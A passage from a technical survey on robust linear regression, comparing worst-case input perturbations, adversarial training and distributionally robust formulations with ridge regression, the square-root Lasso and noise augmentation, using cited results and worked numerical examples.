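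Chandrasekaran and colleagues also considered the case where only some columns of X contain errors. The penalty then covers only the coefficients of those columns. The intercept's column of ones is known exactly, so the intercept is not penalised, just as with input noise.

### Random and worst-case errors in a textbook comparison

In *Robust approximation*, a section of the textbook *Convex Optimization* (2004), Boyd and Vandenberghe set the two kinds of error side by side. For zero-mean random errors in X, they derive the quadratic penalty of noise augmentation. The worst case over a norm ball gives ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂, and they conclude that ridge regression has both interpretations. (They match a penalty of δ‖β‖₂² on the sum of squares with noise of variance δ in each entry. The variance should be δ/n, because all n rows contribute.)

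Their numerical examples use much more restricted errors, and the two approaches give different solutions. In the first example, the data matrix is X + uB, where X is a 20 × 10 matrix of norm 10, B is a known matrix of norm 1, and u is an unknown number between −1 and 1. They computed the least-squares solution for u = 0, the solution with the smallest expected squared error for uniformly distributed u, and the solution with the smallest worst-case error. Least squares gave the smallest residual at u = 0 but much larger ones as u approached −1 or 1. The worst-case solution had a larger residual at u = 0, but it rose little as u moved away from 0. The residuals of the solution for random u fell in between.

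Part of this difference is a difference in strength. The code for the example, by Vandenberghe and Skaf (2005), uses the penalty ⅓‖Bβ‖₂² for random u, since a uniform variable on [−1, 1] has variance ⅓. The worst-case squared norm is

‖r‖₂² + ‖Bβ‖₂² + 2|rᵀBβ|,

so its quadratic penalty is three times as heavy. No choice of variance reproduces the last term, which depends on the angle between r and Bβ. An adversary who controls the whole matrix can always turn the perturbation to point along r. An adversary who controls only u cannot, and the argument for equal paths fails.

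By a standard minimax argument, the worst-case solution still minimises an average, taken over a random u that equals 1 or −1 with suitable probabilities. But these probabilities depend on the labels and are usually unequal, so the noise generally has a nonzero mean.

Ridge regression does better in the second example. X is 50 × 20 with norm 10, and the errors are combinations u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ of two matrices of norm 1, with (u₁, u₂) in the unit disc. Over 100,000 random draws from the disc, the residual norm ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9 for least squares and from 2.0 to 2.6 for the worst-case solution. It also varied far less for ridge regression with λ = 0.02 than for least squares, although ridge regression uses no information about B₁ or B₂. This is one dataset and one value of λ, but it suggests that a ridge penalty can provide much of the worst-case solution's protection even when the penalty's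 shape does not match the errors.

### Separate budgets for the columns

So far, the adversary could divide a single budget freely among features and samples. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) gave each feature its own budget. The perturbation of column j of X may have Euclidean length up to cⱼ, regardless of the perturbations to other columns. They had in mind features produced by noisy pre-processing steps with known error sizes.

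The proof is almost the same as before. The perturbation δⱼ of column j changes the residual vector by −βⱼδⱼ, which has length at most cⱼ|βⱼ|. The adversary can point all of these changes along r by choosing δⱼ = −cⱼ·sign(βⱼ)·r/‖r‖₂. The worst-case residual norm is

‖y − Xβ‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|.

With equal budgets, the penalty is a constant times the ℓ1 norm of β, and the method is the square-root Lasso. The name comes from its use of the residual norm, where the ordinary Lasso uses the square of that norm. The two methods have the same solutions at different penalty strengths.

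Like the lasso, the method sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Let aⱼ be column j of X and r the residual vector. At a solution where r is nonzero, βⱼ is zero whenever |aⱼᵀr| is less than cⱼ‖r‖₂. This inequality holds when the adversary can make column j perpendicular to r without using its whole budget, so a feature gets no weight if a permitted error could make it useless in this way.

Xu and colleagues also allow joint limits on the column lengths. If some norm of the list of column lengths is at most c, the penalty is c times the dual norm of β. A Euclidean limit on the list is the same as a Frobenius budget on the inputs. For β = (1, 2) and c = 1, the penalty is √5 ≈ 2.24 with the Euclidean limit, 3 if each column may change by 1, and 2 if the column lengths must add up to 1. Two perturbations acting together, one with column budgets and one with a Frobenius budget, give the sum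 of an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 penalty, a form of the method known as the elastic net. (Bertsimas and Copenhaver state the elastic-net result with a limit on each entry in place of each column, but an example later in the same paper rules that out for least squares.)

With column budgets, the worst-case problem no longer matches noise augmentation, which always has a quadratic penalty βᵀSβ. To reproduce a particular square-root Lasso solution, the noise in coordinate j would need variance cⱼ‖r‖₂/(n|βⱼ|), which is infinite when βⱼ = 0. The proportions between these variances also generally change along the solution path, so scaling a fixed noise distribution cannot give the same set of solutions.

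Noise can still guide the choice of budgets. Xu and colleagues suggest setting cⱼ so that a random disturbance of column j has only a small probability of exceeding it, and they show how to bound that probability from the disturbance's first two moments. For independent errors of variance σ², a column of n errors typically has length near σ√n. Even with budgets of that size, the adversary's errors do much more damage than random noise, because they line up with the residuals in every column.

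| The limit applies to | Worst-case residual norm | Same path as isotropic noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the input errors | ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂ | Yes, apart from the endpoints |
| Frobenius norm of input and label errors together | ‖r‖₂ + ρ√(‖β‖₂² + 1) | Yes, apart from exact fits |
| Length of each column | ‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁ | Not in general |
| Length of each row | Not ‖r‖₂ plus a penalty | Not in general |

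The last row of the table is the per-sample budget of adversarial training. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that with this budget, a Euclidean residual norm and a nonzero β, adding a penalty to the residual norm overstates the worst case for almost every residual vector. They also show that when a robust problem and a penalised problem are not equivalent in this sense, their paths may have no solution in common. If the loss is the sum of absolute residuals, however, row budgets give an exact penalty.

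### From a shared budget to adversarial training

The shared budget and the per-sample budget are the two ends of a family of distributionally robust regression problems, which minimise the worst expected loss over all probability distributions close to the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. At order p, it is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances moved, minimised over all ways of moving the mass. At order infinity, the largest distance moved replaces this average.

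Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, analysed this problem for squared loss when only the inputs may move. They proved that for every order p from 2 to infinity, the worst expected loss within distance ε is

max over t of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖\*)²,

where the budgets tᵢ ≥ 0 must satisfy ((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε. Each sample has its own budget, and p determines how unequal the budgets may be. Orders below 2 are useless here, because the adversary can move a tiny amount of mass so far that the squared loss grows without bound while the cost stays fixed.

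At order 2, the loss is largest when tᵢ is proportional to |rᵢ|, and its worst-case value is (s + ε‖β‖\*)². With a Euclidean norm, this equals (‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂)²/n, where ρ = ε√n. The term in parentheses is the worst-case residual norm under a Frobenius budget of ρ on the inputs alone. At order infinity, every tᵢ equals ε, which is adversarial training. The two-point example at β = 1, with residuals 2 and 0 and ε = 1/√2, illustrates the orders between 2 and infinity.

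| Order p | Budget of the first point | Budget of the second point | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 4.09 |
| ∞ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.91 |

The adversary ignores exactly fitted points only at order 2. At higher orders it spreads the budget more evenly, and the worst-case loss depends on the individual residuals as well as their overall size s. Ridge regression minimises s for a given length of β, so the argument that showed the paths were equal no longer applies. The exact match with isotropic noise therefore holds at order 2, but not for adversarial training in general.

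The coincidence also requires the Euclidean norm. If the adversary's perturbation is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is ℓ1, and order 2 gives the square-root Lasso. An ellipsoidal norm, which measures a perturbation δ by √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), has the dual norm √(βᵀSβ). By the same gradient calculation as before, its solutions at order 2, apart from the endpoints, are those of noise augmentation with a second-moment matrix proportional to S. The coincidence therefore extends to correlated noise if the adversary uses the matching ellipsoidal norm.

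Stefansson and colleagues found that when the model can interpolate, the largest radius at which the minimum-norm interpolator is a solution is the same for every order above 2, but typically larger at order 2.

The order seems to matter much less for prediction error. For inputs with bounded entries and Gaussian label noise, Stefansson and colleagues proved that the average squared difference between the fitted values and the true noiseless ones falls at least as fast as 1/√n for all orders. With an ℓ∞ adversary, a sparse true β and inputs that are not too correlated, it falls as fast as 1/n. The radius that achieves these rates does not depend on the variance of the label noise. The order-2 formula λ = εs/‖β‖₂ makes this plausible for a Euclidean adversary, since noisier labels leave larger residuals and so raise the effective ridge strength at a fixed radius. Simulations at orders 2, 3,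 6 and infinity followed the predicted rates. But the proofs give only upper bounds, so one order may still do better than another on some datasets. Stefansson and colleagues leave the search for such cases to future work.

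## Adversarially trained linear regression: when it gives a ridge solution

Because every input has its own radius ε, adversarial training does not in general have the same solutions as ridge regression. It can give a ridge solution, and hence the solution of noise augmentation, only when the data meet further conditions.

### The loss in closed form

Take one training pair with residual r = y − βᵀx. Moving x by δ changes the residual to r − βᵀδ. As δ ranges over all perturbations of length at most ε, βᵀδ takes every value between −ε‖β‖\* and ε‖β‖\*. The error is largest when the change adds to the residual instead of cancelling part of it, so the worst squared error is

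(|r| + ε‖β‖\*)².

Ribeiro and colleagues state this formula for an arbitrary norm. Expanding it and averaging over the training set gives

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2εm‖β‖\* + ε²‖β‖\*²,

where m = (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| is the mean absolute residual. With a Euclidean adversary, the last part is ε²‖β‖₂², which is exactly the penalty from noise with S = ε²I. The cross term in the middle is therefore the whole difference between the two losses.

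In the two-point dataset from the shared-budget problem, both inputs are 1, the labels are 3 and 1, and the model has one coefficient. At β = 1.2 the residuals are 1.8 and −0.2. An adversary with ε = 0.5 moves the first input down to 0.5 and the second up to 1.5, which changes the residuals to 2.4 and −0.8. The average squared error rises by 1.56, from 1.64 to 3.2. Noise of variance 0.25 would also add 0.36 of this increase, and the other 1.2 is the cross term.

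The adversarial solution at this radius is also β = 1.2 here. Noise of variance 0.25 gives β = 1.6, so the cross term causes half of the adversarial solution's shrinkage from the least-squares value of 2.

### A ridge problem with unequal weights

Suppose β is a nonzero solution for a Euclidean adversary and no residual is exactly zero. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢxᵢ = λβ,

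with wᵢ = 1 + ε‖β‖₂/|rᵢ| and λ = ε² + εm/‖β‖₂. This is the optimality condition for ridge regression in which the squared residual of sample i counts wᵢ times. Every such adversarial solution is therefore a weighted ridge solution.

The weights grow as the residuals shrink. A point whose residual equals the adversary's effect ε‖β‖₂ has weight 2, and a point with a tenth of that residual has weight 11. In ordinary least squares, a point's pull on the coefficients is proportional to its residual, so a point the model fits closely has almost no influence. Under adversarial training, the pull is proportional to |rᵢ| + ε‖β‖₂, so it stays substantial even when the residual is close to zero.

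In the two-point example at ε = 0.5, the weights are 1.33 for the badly fitted point and 4 for the other. For radii between 0.62 and 1, the solution stays at β = 1, where it fits the second point exactly and the weight formula no longer applies. With enough coefficients, the model can fit all the points exactly at every radius up to a threshold.

The weights depend on the solution, so they don't give it directly, but they do suggest an algorithm. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, start with equal weights, solve the ridge problem, recompute the weights from its residuals and repeat. The method rests on an identity for nonnegative a and b:

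(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η).

With a = |rᵢ| and b = ε‖β‖₂, the right-hand side is a ridge objective for any fixed η. The best η is a/(a + b), which gives the weights above. (The paper's printed weights omit the factor ε.) A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero when a residual is zero.

For an ℓ∞ adversary, each coefficient also has its own ridge penalty, which grows as the coefficient approaches zero. On genetic data from 504 wheat lines, this version of the algorithm converged in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same algorithm to solve the regressions within a larger method.

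Matching ordinary ridge regression, with equal weights, is harder. Separating the two parts of wᵢ turns the optimality condition into

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + ε‖β‖₂ · (1/n) Σᵢ sign(rᵢ)xᵢ = (ε² + εm/‖β‖₂) β.

A ridge solution requires the first sum to be a multiple of β. The adversarial solution can therefore be a ridge solution only if the second sum, in which each input is multiplied by the sign of its residual, is also a multiple of β. There is no reason to expect this in most datasets, but it holds if the second sum is zero or proportional to the first.

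### Residuals that all have the same sign

The second sum is zero if the inputs are centred, meaning that they average to zero, and every residual is positive. In that case the mean absolute residual is also constant, because

m = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ) = ȳ,

where ȳ is the average label. The cross term becomes 2εȳ‖β‖₂, an ordinary penalty on the length of β. The loss then depends on β only through the mean squared residual and ‖β‖₂, and it increases in both, so the argument from the shared-budget problem applies and the solution is a ridge solution. The effective ridge strength is

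λ = ε² + εȳ/‖β‖₂.

Conversely, any ridge solution with positive residuals on such data is the adversarial solution at some radius ε, because the right-hand side rises continuously from zero to infinity as ε grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove this in their 2023 paper. Their condition for positive residuals is that the labels are positive and the dual norm of β is at most the smallest ratio yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ in the data. No prediction can then exceed its label. A single point with a large input and a small label can make this condition very strict. They also prove a more general version, which allows residuals of both signs as long as none is zero and the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its residual, sum to zero. The two-point example satisfies this version because its inputs are equal and its residuals have opposite signs. At ε = 0.5, the matching noise variance is therefore 0.25 + 0.5·1/1.2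 ≈ 0.67, and ridge regression with λ = 0.67 does give β = 1.2.

The positive-label case requires a model without an intercept. With an unpenalised intercept, the residuals at the solution could not all be positive, since raising the intercept slightly would reduce every one of them. Without an intercept, adding 100 to every label raises ȳ and makes adversarial training shrink the coefficients more, although it does not change the ridge solution when the inputs are centred. The coefficients of a temperature model would then depend on whether the labels were in Celsius or kelvin, even though the two scales differ only by a constant.

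The ridge and Euclidean adversarial paths look similar on the diabetes data, whose labels are positive and measure disease progression after a year. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) computes both paths at 200 strengths each and finds that all the adversarial coefficients drop to zero at a radius of about 0.3. The 2023 paper explains the drop by proving that zero is a solution once ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/Σᵢ|yᵢ|. As the coefficients approach zero, the effective ridge strength given above goes to infinity, so no finite noise variance matches this end of the path.

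The 2023 paper also marks the part of the path where no prediction exceeds its label. The adversarial and penalised paths remain extremely similar outside this part, probably because the sum of the absolute residuals exceeds the sum of the residuals by only twice the total size of the negative ones, so m hardly changes if a few residuals become slightly negative.

### Gaussian inputs and noisy labels

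With an intercept or centred labels, the residuals have both signs. For this case, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if the input distribution is symmetric around zero, sign(rᵢ)xᵢ should average to zero over many samples, so the previous result should hold approximately. This argument assumes that the signs of the residuals are unrelated to the inputs. But when the coefficients are too small, points with large true values tend to have positive residuals, so the signs and the inputs are correlated.

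For Gaussian data the correlation can be worked out exactly, and it turns out to preserve the match with ridge regression. Let x be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let y = bᵀx + ζ, where b is the vector of true coefficients and ζ is independent Gaussian label noise of variance τ². The residual of any β is (b − β)ᵀx + ζ. It is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

s² = (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β) + τ².

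The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is always c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. With unlimited data, the adversarial loss is therefore

s² + 2cεs‖β‖₂ + ε²‖β‖₂².

This is the same as the loss under a shared budget, except for the factor c in the cross term. It again depends on β only through s and ‖β‖₂ and increases in both, so the minimiser is a ridge solution,

β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σb.

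Setting the gradient to zero gives the effective ridge strength:

λ = (ε² + cεs/‖β‖₂) / (1 + cε‖β‖₂/s).

The cross term strengthens the penalty in the numerator of this formula, because a longer coefficient vector increases the cross term, and weakens it in the denominator, because larger residuals also increase the cross term, so training puts more weight on fitting the data. The two effects balance when s = ε‖β‖₂, and λ then equals ε². If the residuals are typically larger than the adversary's effect on the predictions, λ exceeds ε².

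Suppose Σ = I, the true coefficients have length 1, the label noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5. Ridge regression multiplies the true coefficients by 1/(1 + λ). The adversarial solution has length 0.517, so s² = 1 + 0.483² ≈ 1.23 and s ≈ 1.11. The numerator of λ is about 1.107 and the denominator about 1.186, which gives λ ≈ 0.93. This agrees with the length, since 1/1.93 ≈ 0.52. Random noise therefore needs a variance of 0.93 per coordinate to reproduce the adversarial solution. Noise of variance ε² = 0.25 would leave the coefficients at 0.8 of their true values.

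The matching variance depends strongly on the label noise, even though the radius is 0.5 in every row below.

| Variance of the label noise | Length of β (true length 1) | Matching noise variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 7.5 |
| 5.3 or more | 0 | none (infinite) |

Noise augmentation with a fixed variance would give the same β in every row, because independent label noise only adds a constant to its loss. In adversarial training, label noise makes the residuals larger, and the cross term multiplies them by the length of β. Replacing an adversary with random noise therefore requires knowing how noisy the labels are as well as the radius.

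The same example tests the approximate argument for symmetric inputs. That argument replaces the adversarial loss with the mean squared residual plus (ε‖β‖₂ + a)², where a is the average of sign(rᵢ)yᵢ at the adversarial solution. Here a is about 1.07, and the minimiser of the approximate loss has length 0.37 instead of 0.52, even with unlimited data. The approximation correctly gives a ridge solution, but with the wrong penalty strength. The error is smaller when the adversary shrinks the coefficients less, because the signs of the residuals then depend less on the inputs.

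The exact argument also requires the ratio of the mean absolute residual to s to be the same for every β, which symmetry alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the labels have no noise. The ratio is 1 if β is wrong in a single coordinate, but about 0.71 if it is wrong by the same amount in two. The loss then depends on which coefficients are wrong as well as on s, so its minimiser need not be a ridge solution.

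### Earlier versions of the Gaussian result

The formula for isotropic inputs with label noise goes back to Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They studied how much accuracy on clean data a model must give up to gain accuracy on adversarial data. To find the best trade-offs, they minimised weighted sums of the two errors and showed that every minimiser is a shrunken copy of b. When all the weight is on the adversarial error, their equations for the amount of shrinkage reduce to the formula for λ above.

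Javanmard and colleagues also analysed training on finite data, with the number of samples n proportional to the dimension d. The trade-off between clean and adversarial error approached the best possible curve as n/d grew. Adversarial training reduced the clean error when there were more coefficients than samples and increased it when data were plentiful. A fixed ridge penalty has a similar drawback when data are plentiful, because it keeps shrinking the coefficients even when overfitting is no longer a problem.

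Many methods merely rescale the coefficients when the inputs are isotropic, so the connection with ridge regression is easy to miss in that case. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, allowed a general covariance Σ. They measured the adversarial error against the noiseless value bᵀx and proved that the minimiser is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σb. If λ = 1, for example, the coefficient along a principal direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its true value, and one along a direction with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), which studies adversaries with other norms, credits Xing and colleagues with this ridge result.

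Without label noise, there are two thresholds. For Σ = I, Xing and colleagues found that the minimiser is exactly b when ε is at most c ≈ 0.80 and exactly zero when ε is at least 1/c ≈ 1.25. Between the thresholds,

λ = (ε² − cε)/(1 − cε),

so a radius of 1 gives λ = 1 and halves the coefficients. Xing and colleagues say that the results are similar when the error is measured against noisy labels, but the lower threshold then disappears. At β = b the residuals are pure label noise. Shrinking β slightly reduces the cross term in proportion to the shrinkage, while s² rises only with its square. Any positive radius therefore shrinks the coefficients.

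Xing and colleagues also used the ridge formula to avoid adversarial training. Their method first estimates b and Σ by standard techniques, then computes λ from these estimates and applies the ridge formula. The first stage can use known structure, such as a b with few nonzero entries. However, the final estimate is generally not sparse when the inputs are correlated, because multiplying by (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ mixes the coefficients.

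### Adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent

People usually train models in small steps instead of solving for the minimiser directly. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed stochastic gradient descent in which each step uses one new Gaussian data point, moved within the radius to where the loss is largest. When the dimension is large, the average step is a ridge regression step. Its ridge strength is the λ from the formula above, with the current β in place of the final one, and its learning rate is the nominal rate times 1 + cε‖β‖₂/s.

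The ridge strength therefore changes during training. At ε = 0.5, it is about 4.1 when the typical residual is ten times the length of β, 0.46 when the two are equal, and 0.06 when the residual is a tenth of the length. If the model starts from small coefficients, the penalty is heavy at first and weakens as the fit improves.

Sabelli compared this process with stochastic gradient descent on ordinary ridge regression, using the same changing strength and learning rate. The two processes have the same average steps and differ only in their random fluctuations. Over a fixed training time, and as long as the errors and coefficients stay within fixed bounds, their prediction errors and coefficient lengths differ by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π). Numerically, the two processes followed very similar paths at several adversarial radii.

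If the ratio ‖β‖₂/s converges during training, so does the ridge strength. Sabelli proved that the coefficient along each principal direction of the inputs then approaches its ridge value for the limiting strength. Sabelli also showed that the ratio stays within fixed bounds, but the evidence that it converges comes from simulations. The equation for the limiting ratio has no term for label noise, so it applies only to noiseless labels.

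With a fixed learning rate, stochastic gradient descent does not end exactly at a ridge solution. The fluctuations along each direction become negligible as the dimension grows, but they add up across the many directions. According to Sabelli's formulas, the final prediction error is larger than that of the ridge solution by a factor that depends on the learning rate. The extra error also changes the ratio ‖β‖₂/s, and with it the ridge strength. In the noiseless isotropic case at ε = 0.5, for example, the adversarial minimiser is exactly b, which corresponds to λ = 0. With a fixed learning rate, however, the errors of stochastic gradient descent never vanish, so its ridge strength stays positive and it still shrinks the coefficients. As the learning rate goes to zero, this discrepancy vanishes and the limit agrees with the result of Xing and colleagues.

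## Adversarially trained linear regression: when no added noise gives the same solution

Adversarial training can fit every label exactly at a small enough positive radius, and it can set every coefficient to zero at a large enough finite radius. Training with isotropic input noise of positive, finite variance does neither.

### One data point

In a model with one coefficient β and a single training pair, x = 1 and y = 1, adding input noise of variance σ² gives the objective (1 − β)² + σ²β². Its minimiser is β = 1/(1 + σ²), so any positive variance shrinks the coefficient below 1. Adversarial training instead minimises the square of |1 − β| + ε|β|. This sum is linear in β between 0 and 1, so the solution is exactly 1 when ε is below 1 and exactly 0 when ε is above 1.

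At σ = ε = 0.5, training with noise gives β = 0.8 and adversarial training gives β = 1, although both perturbations change a prediction by the same root-mean-square amount. At β = 1, the average loss under noise and the worst-case loss are both 0.25. Moving to β = 0.8 lowers the average loss to 0.20 but raises the worst-case loss to 0.36.

Shrinking β from 1 by a small amount h creates a residual of h. Under noise, this adds only h² to the squared error but reduces the penalty by about 2σ²h, so a little shrinkage always lowers the loss. The adversary instead adds its effect to the residual before the sum is squared. Shrinkage changes that sum by h − εh, so it lowers the loss only if ε exceeds 1. Near β = 0, the noise penalty grows with β² while the fit improves in proportion to β, so the noise solution never reaches zero.

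With one input dimension, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of β all equal |β|, so the mismatch comes entirely from taking a maximum instead of an average.

### The interpolation threshold

The exact fit survives in larger problems. Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coefficients as samples, so that some β fits every label. In 2023 Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the interpolator with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if the radius is at most

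ε̄ = 1/(n · maxᵢ |α̂ᵢ|).

Here α̂ is the vector α that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the adversary. Standard software can solve this problem, so an analyst can compute the threshold before adversarial training.

The number α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible dual norm changes with the label yᵢ. Suppose the model misses label i by a small amount h. The dual norm of β can then fall by |α̂ᵢ|h, which reduces the adversary's effect on each of the n samples by ε|α̂ᵢ|h. These reductions total nε|α̂ᵢ|h, while the error on sample i rises by h. Missing the label therefore does not help as long as nε|α̂ᵢ| ≤ 1, and the threshold ε̄ is the largest radius at which this holds for every sample. The published proof makes the same comparison with subgradients. At an exact fit, every absolute residual has a kink, where its slope can take any value from −1 to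 1. Above ε̄, the optimality condition would require a slope outside that range.

For a Euclidean adversary the threshold has an explicit form. Let v = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so that the minimum-norm interpolator is β̂ = Xᵀv. Then

ε̄ = ‖β̂‖₂/(n · maxᵢ |vᵢ|).

This threshold is at least the smallest singular value of X divided by n, and at most the largest singular value divided by √n. When inputs are nearly parallel, the smallest singular value is tiny, so the threshold can be tiny too.

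At the other end of the path, zero is a solution if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where ‖Xᵀy‖ is again measured in the adversary's norm. A small step away from zero improves the fit but also lets the adversary increase the error, both in proportion to the step's length. Above this radius, the adversary's effect is larger than the improvement in every direction.

For example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels 2 and 1, the only exact fit is β = (2, 1). The Euclidean thresholds are √5/4 ≈ 0.56 for interpolation and √5/3 ≈ 0.75 for the zero solution. The corresponding ℓ∞ thresholds are 0.5 and 0.67.

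| Radius ε | Euclidean adversary | ℓ∞ adversary | Isotropic noise with σ² = ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.52, 0.76) |
| 0.6 | (1.85, 1) | (0.38, 0) | (1.16, 0.58) |
| 0.7 | (1.50, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.01, 0.51) |
| 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.88, 0.44) |

With isotropic noise, the first coefficient is always twice the second, but with the Euclidean adversary it never is when the radius lies between the thresholds. At radius 0.6, for instance, the adversarially trained solution still fits the second label exactly, and only the first residual has grown. So on this dataset, no positive, finite noise variance reproduces the Euclidean adversary's solution at any radius.

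(The 2022 preprint by Ribeiro and colleagues gave a simpler guarantee, that the solution interpolates whenever ε is below the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value. In this dataset that entry is 1, yet at ε = 0.8 the zero vector has a lower loss than the exact fit. The 2023 theorem gives the correct threshold.)

### What noise can and cannot do near an exact fit

In larger problems too, training with isotropic noise gives the minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit as σ² goes to zero, for the same reason as with one data point. This holds when the loss is averaged over the noise distribution, not over a finite set of fixed noisy copies.

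Noise that avoids certain directions is an exception. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, suppose the noise is only along (2, −1), which is perpendicular to x. This noise does not change the predictions of β = (1, 2), so β has zero residual and zero penalty and is the solution at every variance. In general, if the noise varies in every direction perpendicular to all the training inputs, and in no other direction, the solution is the minimum-norm interpolator. This is also the solution for a Euclidean adversary at any radius up to ε̄.

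The agreement is not very useful, because the noise only selects among exact fits and does not discourage exact fitting. Above ε̄, adversarial training starts to leave residuals, so the two solutions differ. If the noise has any variance along β̂, the exact fit is no longer the solution.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed the contrast in simulations with 60 samples, 200 independent Gaussian features and noisy labels. The training error of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually towards zero as the penalty decreased, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero when the radius shrank to the value the theorem predicts. They saw the same abrupt drop in data with a single hidden factor, random nonlinear features of the diabetes data and wheat genetic data.

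The threshold also grew faster than the typical size of the inputs as the number of features increased. A model with many more coefficients than samples may therefore interpolate even at radii that seem large. This may be undesirable, because an exact fit reproduces the noise in the labels. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for a fixed design with Gaussian label noise and large enough n, the radii for which they can guarantee good predictions under an ℓ∞ adversary lie above the interpolation threshold.

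### Sparse solutions from an ℓ∞ adversary

With more than one input dimension, the choice of norm can make the two rules differ further. For an ℓ∞ adversary, which may shift every coordinate by up to ε, the dual norm is ‖β‖₁. This norm has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero, so a coefficient stays at zero unless its feature improves the fit by enough. In the table, the second coefficient is already zero at radius 0.6 under this adversary. On the diabetes data, the coefficient path under the ℓ∞ adversary is almost indistinguishable from that of the lasso.

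Adding noise whose distribution does not depend on β always gives the penalty βᵀSβ. Changing S stretches or rotates this quadratic but never gives it a kink at zero. So when the noise varies in every direction, a coefficient is exactly zero only by coincidence.

The ℓ∞ adversary and isotropic noise give different solutions even as the perturbations shrink to zero. For x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the ℓ∞ adversary gives (0, 2.5), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, at every radius below 2. The solution under isotropic noise tends to (1, 2), which is also the limit for the Euclidean adversary.

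The adversary's worst perturbation shifts each coordinate j by ε, either with or against the sign of βⱼ, depending on the residual. Random noise could follow the same pattern by taking the values +εs and −εs with equal probability, where s is the vector of signs of β. This noise has covariance S = ε²ssᵀ and gives the penalty ε²‖β‖₁², which is one term of the adversary's loss, but it doesn't produce the cross term. It also depends on β, so its distribution has to change whenever a coefficient changes sign.

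### Noise that adapts to the coefficients

The noise variance could also depend on the coefficients. Independent noise with variance vⱼ in coordinate j adds the penalty Σⱼ vⱼβⱼ². If vⱼ = v/|βⱼ|, this becomes v‖β‖₁, the lasso penalty.

Li, Liu and Liu (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *AdaPtive Noisy Data Augmentation for Regularized Estimation of Undirected Graphical Models*. To find which variables in a network depend directly on one another, they regressed each variable on all the others. Their method leaves the existing inputs unchanged and appends rows, each with a noise vector as input and, for centred data, a label of zero. It fits ordinary least squares to the enlarged dataset, recomputes the noise variances from the new coefficients, draws new noise and repeats. A row with input e and label zero adds (βᵀe)² to the loss, which again averages βᵀSβ. In their experiments, the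 method converged within 20 iterations.

Li and Liu (2022), in *Adaptive Noisy Data Augmentation for Regularized Estimation and Inference*, list the penalties that different noise variances produce in linear regression. A constant variance gives ridge regression, a variance of v/|βⱼ| gives the lasso, and the sum of the two gives the elastic net.

These formulas compute the variance from the current β, but each least-squares fit holds the variance fixed, which changes the strength of the penalty. With the denominator fixed, the slope of vβⱼ²/|βⱼ| at the solution is 2v in absolute value, compared with v for v|βⱼ|. With many noise rows, the iterations therefore settle at a lasso solution with twice the stated penalty, though an analyst who tunes v by its results would not notice. In the one-point example x = y = 1, noise of variance v/|β| gives β = 1 − v for v below 1, whereas the lasso with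 penalty v gives 1 − v/2.

So adaptive noise can imitate an ℓ1 penalty, but imperfectly. The required variance goes to infinity as a coefficient approaches zero, and in practice the estimates get close to zero without reaching it. Li and colleagues therefore run on the order of a hundred extra iterations and set a coefficient to zero if its estimates change sign and stay below a cutoff.

Adaptive noise also fails to reproduce the exact fit. In the one-point example, 1 − v is below 1 for every positive v, but the adversary's solution is exactly 1 at every radius below 1. Matching the adversary takes weights on the samples as well. Suppose β is a solution for an ℓ∞ adversary, with no zero coefficients or residuals, and let m be the mean absolute residual. As with a Euclidean adversary, β then solves a weighted ridge problem. Sample i has weight 1 + ε‖β‖₁/|rᵢ|, and coefficient j has the penalty

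ε(m + ε‖β‖₁)/|βⱼ|.

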